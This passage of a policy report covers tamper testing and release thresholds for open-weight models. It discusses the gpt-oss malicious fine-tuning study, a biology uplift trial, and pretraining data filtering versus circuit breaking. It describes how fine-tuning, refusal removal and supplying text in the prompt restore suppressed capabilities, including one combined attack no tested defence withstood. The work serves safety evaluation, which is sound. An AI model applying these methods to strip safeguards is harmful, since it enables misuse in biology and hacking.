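| A | 54 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| B | 58 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| C | 62 | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| D | 66 | 4 | Fail | Pass |

Models C and D break the absolute rule but satisfy the marginal one. If B had been released before A, its gain would have been 8 points, so it would have broken the marginal rule but satisfied the absolute one.

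The marginal rule has loosened with every release. At the start it would have stopped any model that scored above 55, but after D it permits a model that scores 71. An attacker can do more with a model at 71 than with one at 55, even if the scores rose gradually. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, but they warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to a dangerous level without any one of them making a clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues likewise tell developers to review cumulative trends periodically.

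The absolute rule also has a weakness when some developers are outside its reach. If a foreign developer releases a model that scores 70, the rule still forbids domestic developers to release one that scores 65, although anyone can already download the more capable model. The ban would then be a burden and prevent very little harm. It might prevent some, since the new model could be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less prone to error, and test scores would not show these differences. But the marginal rule is more sensible in that situation.

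A marginal rule also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Comparing a model with the best closed model is more permissive than comparing it with the best open one, because closed models are several months ahead. This may be too permissive, since a closed model's developer can monitor its users and ban them. Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier to decide how much scrutiny a release deserves, with the most for models that exceed it and only light checks for models well below it. Under this approach, an open-weight model needs less scrutiny as the best closed models improve.

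A marginal rule is also harder to measure against, because the gain is the difference between two maximum scores and testers have only a lower bound on each. If they work hard on the new model and neglect the old one, the gain will look too large. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they tampered with gpt-oss but not with the rival open-weight models, and so underestimated the rivals' worst case. The rule that a failure is conclusive therefore holds only for an absolute threshold, since a developer who fails a marginal test can reply that the older model would have scored higher if testers had tried harder.

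An absolute threshold can change over time. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level depends partly on how well a society can withstand an attack, for instance whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. A government could deliberately raise its ceiling after improving such defences, whereas the ceiling under a marginal rule rises automatically when somebody releases a better model.

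### From a test score to a real harm

The scores discussed so far measure danger only indirectly, because WMDP-Bio is a proxy benchmark. It tests knowledge that relates to a hazard but isn't dangerous itself. Experts wrote its four-choice questions about processes and laboratory techniques that have both peaceful and harmful uses. It doesn't test whether a model can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment or carry out a long task with tools.

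O'Brien and colleagues found another flaw in the benchmark, which is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% without any knowledge of biology. They had trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50%, so it scored just 4 points higher on the raw benchmark than this strategy does.

They therefore used two cleaned-up versions. For one, they discarded the questions that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures how probable each answer is as a continuation of the question. The model never sees the four options together, so it can't compare their lengths or styles.

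The result of a tampering test can depend on which version of the test is used. One kind of tampering, which alters a model's internal signals instead of its weights, was surprisingly effective against filtered models on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology. If so, a model could exceed a ceiling without becoming more dangerous.

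Even an accurate high score is weak evidence of danger. For example, the Llama model that scored 70% for Che and colleagues is small and dates from 2024. Low scores are more informative. Wallace and colleagues say that a good result on their hacking tests does not establish a high level of risk, but a poor one strongly indicates that the model lacks necessary skills. A low maximum score would therefore be reassuring, but tests can never quite establish one because they only give lower bounds on what a model can do.

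#### The laboratory trial

A more direct approach is to test whether a model helps people do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

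The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). On benchmarks, models of that period had outperformed experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The gap between test scores and practical help is striking, but the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results suggest that AI may have helped. People with AI did better on cell culture, at 69% compared with 55%, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures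 at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

Active Site ran the trial, and its commentary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect, with signs of a modest one. That seems a fair reading for beginners using unmodified models in mid-2025, but it doesn't carry over directly to a ceiling after tampering. Nobody had fine-tuned the models to be better at biology, and the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

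#### What went wrong in the laboratory

People disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Some blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help much, and even a high benchmark score would be little cause for concern. Others thought the 2025 models had given bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) looked for the answer in the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran the project jointly. It focused on a task whose first step, choosing DNA fragments, can be done entirely at a computer.

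In the original analysis, only 12 of the 56 people with AI who had requested the right materials succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. By their count, 27 people used the wrong fragments in their last attempt, another four used the wrong method, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about double the 21% implied by the original count.

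The 41% figure may overestimate how well everyone would have done with a correct plan. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more skilled at lab work, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. But the reanalysis still weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, because many participants went wrong before that skill could matter, and the models had often given them incorrect advice.

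Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They did not repeat the trial with these models, so how much more a beginner would now achieve is unmeasured. Still, their report makes the 2025 result a poor basis for setting a threshold today. If newer models turn the same knowledge into better advice, a new model with the same benchmark score as a harmless 2025 model might not be harmless in a beginner's hands.

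## The gpt-oss test and what later releases have reported

A limit on what a model can do after tampering helps with a release decision only if someone tampers with the model and tests it before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b and described the work when it released the weights in August 2025. The results suggest that the release added little risk, but outsiders can't fully check that conclusion because OpenAI has not published the threshold it used.

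### What OpenAI set out to measure

Developers of earlier open-weight models tended to estimate possible harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues instead used a method they called malicious fine-tuning to find out how capable gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it to do harm.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI labels a model "High" in one of these fields if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without the model. Wallace and colleagues tampered with gpt-oss to test it in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because the model was not close to High there and a little more training was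 unlikely to change that.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. One round rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. To make it more skilled, OpenAI also trained it on biology-related tasks using a web browser and on 264 cybersecurity "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the tampered versions.

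The work relied on OpenAI's own training software and experience, which few attackers could match. The computing power is easier to obtain. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at $3 per hour. An attacker near the top of the seven-figure budget range that Wallace and colleagues assumed could therefore pay for a run of that size, but not for all the experiments that precede it. Expertise and data would probably limit that attacker more than hardware.

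Wallace and colleagues compared the tampered model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it.

### Results in biology

The biology tests covered different parts of the work, and for each one OpenAI had scores from human experts:

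| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss-120b after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Finding faults in published lab procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
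| Finding faults in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile of the group OpenAI tested.

On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, and the tampered model scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a browser. The extra biology training seems to have mattered less, which fits the idea that the knowledge was already in the weights.

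The tampered model was weak at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed, even after OpenAI added training data aimed at that skill. It also handled only text, so it couldn't interpret a photograph of an experiment.

The tampered model scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In the model card, which reports on the release version rather than the near-final one, o3 scored higher on know-how too. SecureBio, the non-profit that later worked on the laboratory reanalysis, ran four further tests. On average, the tampered model scored about the same as o3 on these and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

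### Results in cybersecurity

Malicious fine-tuning had much less effect in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training rose by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, the tampered model scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, and no model, including o3, could complete any of them without hints. Other methods of improving gpt-oss's performance added at most four points.

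Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-resourced attacker working in private might be able to make that number of tries, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's researchers give two reasons for the small gain. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of the remaining failures came from managing time poorly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, so extra practice on hacking puzzles did not improve them much.

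### Below High, and close to what was already available

OpenAI drew an absolute conclusion and a marginal one from these results.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after tampering. Wallace and colleagues support this conclusion largely by comparison, since the tampered model mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

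The conclusion seems safe for cybersecurity, because both models were far from being able to attack a network on their own. The margin in biology may have been narrow. METR, a research organisation that reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold, noting that it beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use and fell short only on finding faults in published procedures. OpenAI had also just begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed model, as High in biology. If o3 was near the threshold and the tampered gpt-oss was near o3, somewhat better tampering might have changed the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues accept that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, partly because their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

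OpenAI's conclusion about what gpt-oss adds beyond existing open-weight models covers only biology. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the tampered gpt-oss. OpenAI had not tampered with the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. However, on questions about faults in unpublished procedures, gpt-oss was significantly better than all three other models, both before and after tampering. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

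This conclusion depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the tampered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the testing, and OpenAI's further comparisons showed that they were competitive with the tampered gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before those two releases, the same scores would have looked like a bigger advance. Other developers' releases thus made a marginal standard easier to meet.

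OpenAI has not said how much each conclusion counted in its decision. Wallace and colleagues write that the results, taken together, "contributed to our decision to release the model", and that OpenAI also considers how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available when judging overall risk. The model card puts the absolute question first and presents the marginal one as a further check on a model that had not reached High. This suggests, but does not establish, that the absolute conclusion was the main condition for release and the marginal one supported it. It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done with a model that reached High but added no capability beyond what rival models already had.

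In their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Wallace and colleagues no longer mention the decision to release gpt-oss. They say the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" was limited.

### The part played by the pretraining filter

OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's own evidence suggests that this filtering does not explain the model's modest biology scores.

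Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, whose biology data had been halved, with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose data had not. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse requests, as they had gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well on biology. They therefore detected no substantial effect from halving the data.

This is weak evidence against filtering in general. A model trained on half of the hazardous biology texts may know nearly as much about the subject as one trained on all of them, particularly if the texts repeat each other. The two models may also differ in other ways that affect biology. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effect of filtering depends on how a developer does it. They add that comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

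Wallace and colleagues see a possible benefit in the result. If doubling the biology data makes little difference, an attacker may not gain much from a quick round of extra pretraining on biology. They did not test this, and they list restoring the filtered documents among the changes that might have raised the scores further. OpenAI's absolute conclusion therefore covers an attacker who draws out and sharpens what gpt-oss already knew, but is less informative about one who tries to teach the model what OpenAI had removed.

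### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR published its own account in October 2025.

OpenAI showed the reviewers an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. It also held a question-and-answer session, which lasted one hour according to the model card. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a tampered o4-mini. METR was therefore commenting on a method OpenAI had tried on another model, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' advice. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

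METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned the test on published lab procedures, because o3's results had made it the likeliest to decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI responded with several changes:

- It corrected an earlier version of that test, which had overestimated performance, and ran all the models again.
- It added training data aimed at finding faults in procedures.
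- It stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker to have.
- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so that readers could tell refusal from inability.
- It showed how some scores changed with more attempts.

The test on unpublished procedures was also a response to the outside reviewers, who wanted a measure the model could not have seen in training.

METR says OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight, and the difference may be a recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations. It declined a proposal to drop the published-procedures test from its criteria on the grounds that the test covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because it had nothing else that gave the same signal.

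METR regards one of its recommendations as only partly addressed, and that recommendation is the most important for anyone who wants to use this study as a model for regulation. METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, including which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. In terms of the earlier formula, OpenAI published an estimate of H(B) and a description of B, but not T.

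METR's review also did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether the reasons for the thresholds were valid, or to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the weights for others to build on. The start-up might mean no harm, but the study would not have covered the retrained model.

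METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study. The reference concerned the High criteria, which METR was least satisfied with. The review is good evidence that outside advice made OpenAI's attack stronger, but it does not independently confirm that the tampered model was below High, since METR ran no tests of its own and never saw the threshold.

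### What developers have disclosed since

Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of this kind before release. They had reviewed the documentation for ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six of the ten reports described some selection of training data for safety, but only OpenAI's described a tampering test. The other nine developers included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Z.ai.

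Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have done something without reporting it, and suggest that good methods may not yet exist. A developer has little to gain from voluntarily publishing the results of such a test, since a bad result would be awkward and a good one is hard to prove. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations of the model as released.

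The survey used download figures from October 2025. Casper and colleagues repeated their statement about gpt-oss in a version posted in August 2026, but did not extend the survey to newer models. It is therefore not evidence about Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon's Ergo or the latest open models from Meta and Nvidia. Published results for some of the later models measure other things:

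| Model | Published result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology and cyber scores before and after malicious fine-tuning | OpenAI |
| Nine other widely downloaded models of 2025 | No mention of a tampering test in the developers' reports | Casper and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber tests of the model roughly as released | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | Cyber tests before the weights came out, with no fine-tuned version reported | UK AISI and CAISI |
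| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber tests after the weights came out | AISI |
| Ergo | Coding, science and office benchmarks, speed and cost | Amazon |

The entries for 2026 come from individual announcements and assessments, so they do not show that nobody tampered with these models before release.

The question is still open for newer models such as Ergo. Amazon's launch announcement of December 2026 promotes the freedom to customise Ergo with one's own data, and reports that it beat GPT-5.5, a closed OpenAI model of the previous generation, on Amazon's private software tasks (Amazon, 2026). That score describes the model before customisation. The reassuring result for gpt-oss cannot carry over to models that are so much more capable. Wallace and colleagues themselves expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

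### A government test before the weights came out

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, while it was available only as a hosted model. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company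 networks without further human help if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks, so removing its refusals would have added little to its cyber scores, as with gpt-oss. A test of the unmodified model was therefore a better guide to its capability after tampering than it would be in biology, which the assessment did not cover.

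More training could still have raised the cyber scores, and it seems to have done so in Moonshot's next release. The institutes placed Kimi K3 well below the frontier in July, but its further-trained successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly matched a closed frontier model from June. The tests differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, and Moonshot has far more expertise than the attacker OpenAI imagined. Even so, OpenAI's finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking looks like a poor general rule.

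The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Fine-tuning it would have required the weights or a service that let outsiders retrain it, neither of which ordinary hosted access provides. A government that wants a tampering test before release therefore needs the developer either to share the weights early or to run the test, as OpenAI did. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can run the test, but the result comes too late to affect the release.

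## How data filtering changes what fine-tuning can reach

To keep a tampered model below a capability ceiling in a field it would otherwise know well, a developer has to limit what the model learns during pretraining, usually by filtering the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far.

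An attacker only has to remove the refusals from a model trained to refuse, so its suppressed knowledge should return abruptly during fine-tuning, possibly even when the training text is unrelated. If the subject was instead filtered out of the model's original training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model, which should happen gradually and only with text that contains the missing knowledge.

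### The Deep Ignorance models

The central experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more scientific papers. The models differed only in how the researchers had filtered this text.

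The full filter has two stages. The first searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms associated with hazardous biology. About nine documents in ten contain fewer than two of the terms and go straight into the training data. A small language model then classifies the rest by whether they deal with hazardous biology. Because few documents reach this second stage, building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

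The "strong" version skips the second check and discards every document the word list catches, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the last stage. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The "weak" version filters the main stage in the same way but uses the second check in the last stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

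O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio and on four general benchmarks. These were the scores before any tampering:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, each answer scored separately | Average of general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

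When the models judged each answer separately, filtering removed nearly all of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing, which scores 25%. On the multiple-choice version, it removed only about half. O'Brien, the lead author, wrote in an online summary that the filtered models scored close to random chance, but that is true only of the first test.

To test whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam-style questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 general multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points on the hazardous questions and the gap between them stayed the same, so the filtered model probably did lack the hazardous knowledge.

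General ability hardly changed, although the strong filter lowered the score on a broad test of academic subjects by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. A Llama model of similar size scored 65% on the same multiple-choice questions. A developer filtering a stronger model's training data would have more knowledge to keep out, and we can't tell from this experiment how much of it would get through.

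Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a smaller effect in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then compared models pretrained with and without it. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the model's margin above that fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of harmless knowledge, code and prose showed no significant loss.

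Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict how well a filter will work. They tried six ways of recognising hazardous documents. A large language model with written instructions was the most accurate on their labelled examples, but when they added it as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without any filtering. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. They did not fine-tune the filtered models on hazardous text, so their results don't cover tampering.

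### How far fine-tuning brought the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by "circuit breaking", a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes a hazardous subject. Before tampering, the two approaches were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the models judged each answer separately.

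Fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly undid the circuit breaking, but the same fine-tuning did not improve the filtered models' scores at all. This is the clearest evidence that circuit breaking only suppresses hazardous knowledge, whereas filtered models lack it. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore unlikely to restore that knowledge by accident.

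In their heavier test, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on scientific text related to biological threats. A small amount of this training brought the circuit-breaking models back to the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but they still trailed the unfiltered model after more than ten times as much fine-tuning.

Accounts differ on how far the filtered models recovered, partly because O'Brien and colleagues plotted the post-tampering scores but didn't publish a table of them. In a plain-language account, they wrote that the filtered models stayed "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model. O'Brien described them in a summary as "well below the no-filtering baseline". But Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, cite the same experiment as evidence that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance.

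Both accounts could be right if they compare the filtered model to different baselines. The unfiltered model also improved when the researchers fine-tuned it on the hazardous text, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's original score and still trail the unfiltered model after the same tampering. Comparing the two models after tampering is the better measure of what filtering achieves, because an attacker would fine-tune either one. But whether a filtered model stays under a ceiling depends only on its own score after tampering, so it could exceed the ceiling while still scoring well below the unfiltered model.

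Neither account fits the University of Oxford's announcement, which said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The model did learn from the further training. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that the filtered model resists such training, and do not expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. They hope it will be enough against attackers who have little data.

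Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question even this more modest claim in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They retested the released models and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse, depending on the form of tampering. Their runs were only about 3% as long as the heaviest one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the runs do not show how the models would compare after 10,000 steps. The study also does not challenge the finding that training on unrelated text revives suppressed knowledge but not missing knowledge. But it is a good reason to treat the published resistance as a result about the particular attacks tested. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they say that other tampering might get more out of their models.

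O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models on false information, on the theory that it would be harder to overwrite than gaps would be to fill. They had a language model rewrite biology papers to include either subtle or blatant errors, and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false papers seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough vocabulary from the false papers to guess better.

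### When the user supplies the information

A model trained on filtered data can still use hazardous text in its prompt. On O'Brien and colleagues' 1,000 questions based on summaries of papers, the filtered models scored close to chance without the summary but nearly matched the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

The test made the attacker's task easier by supplying exactly the right passage with every question, which a real search may not find. But the questions were only about single facts, so they don't show whether a model that lacks the background knowledge could plan a long project from many papers, which is closer to what a serious attacker would want.

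Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, since it interferes whenever the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering holds up better against fine-tuning, while circuit breaking can block information in the prompt. Models with both were also harder to defeat by putting sample questions and answers in the prompt or by altering their internal signals.

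The combination fails when an attacker fine-tunes the model and then gives it the summaries. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood this attack. If a standard's attacker budget includes both fine-tuning and a search tool, filtering will do little to lower scores on questions like these.

The developer of a hosted model could make use of this weakness by filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data, keeping it in a separate database, and connecting the model to the database only for trusted users.

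### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has been much less successful when the aim was to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety measures into pretraining, starting with a filter for harmful and toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues report that, even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than models trained on the unfiltered text.

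To find out why, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make two 1.7-billion-weight models from that project, one filtered and one unfiltered, comply with harmful requests. After about 1,200 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. When the prompt included examples of harmful answers, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable.

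Their explanation is that filtering works for precise knowledge and fails for tendencies. In the lock-picking example, only a few manuals describe how to open a particular lock, and a model that never reads them is unlikely to guess the method. But a model can put together an insult from ordinary words, and any text in which one person helps another can teach it to go along with requests. Removing toxic pages therefore takes away examples of rudeness but leaves everything the model needs to produce it.

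Other researchers had proposed that a model needs some exposure to bad text to recognise and avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this may be true of tendencies but doubt it applies to scientific facts.

The evidence for their distinction is suggestive, but the successful and unsuccessful filters came from different teams and were tested on models of different sizes, so something other than the subject matter may explain part of the contrast. Still, the distinction helps sort the risks that a ceiling might cover. Hazardous biology depends heavily on specialised facts. Manipulating people depends much more on general fluency, so a filter would probably do little to limit it. Hacking is in between, since it takes some specialised knowledge and a lot of ordinary skill with software.

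### Filtering words instead of documents

Discarding whole documents also removes useful text. A news report about Syria, for example, may contain only a few sentences on a skin disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the medical tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

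Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. In "loss masking", the model still reads the medical words as context but isn't trained to predict them. "Removal" hides each medical word from the model by replacing it with a blank marker. They compared token and document filters in models with 521 million weights, varying the strictness so that between 3% and 50% of the text was filtered out. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

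Rathi and Radford's main result is a "7000× compute slowdown". They measured how well their largest filtered model predicted medical text, then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. It was about 1/7000 of the filtered model's training compute after removal, and about 1/30 after document filtering.

These figures describe how little medicine the models learned in pretraining. They don't mean an attacker has to do 7,000 times as much work, because an attacker can fine-tune on a concentrated collection of medical text, which teaches the subject much faster than ordinary web pages do.

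On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. An AI grader also rated the models' written answers to common health questions. One model incorrectly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 according to the paper's main text, and by a factor of up to 20 according to a chart caption.

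Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had learned medicine normally and then gone through unlearning. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models needed more text than the unlearned one, by these factors:

| Type of filtering | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to unlearning |
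|---|---|
| Whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Tokens, loss masking | 3 times |
| Tokens, removal | 13 times |

The unlearned model's errors fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, whereas the filtered models improved gradually. This difference is also consistent with fine-tuning releasing knowledge the unlearned model still had, but teaching the filtered models knowledge they lacked.

The figure for whole documents is hard to reconcile with the result in *Deep Ignorance*, where document filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the safeguards applied after pretraining. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, comparison safeguard and measure of recovery, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Until someone tests these differences separately, a developer who filters whole documents shouldn't count on a tenfold advantage.

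A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but this may depend on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused health questions roughly twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

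Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered model could learn when to refuse just by telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This would explain why filtering toxic text has the opposite effect, since most words in a toxic sentence are familiar from harmless text. But models trained without medical text were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

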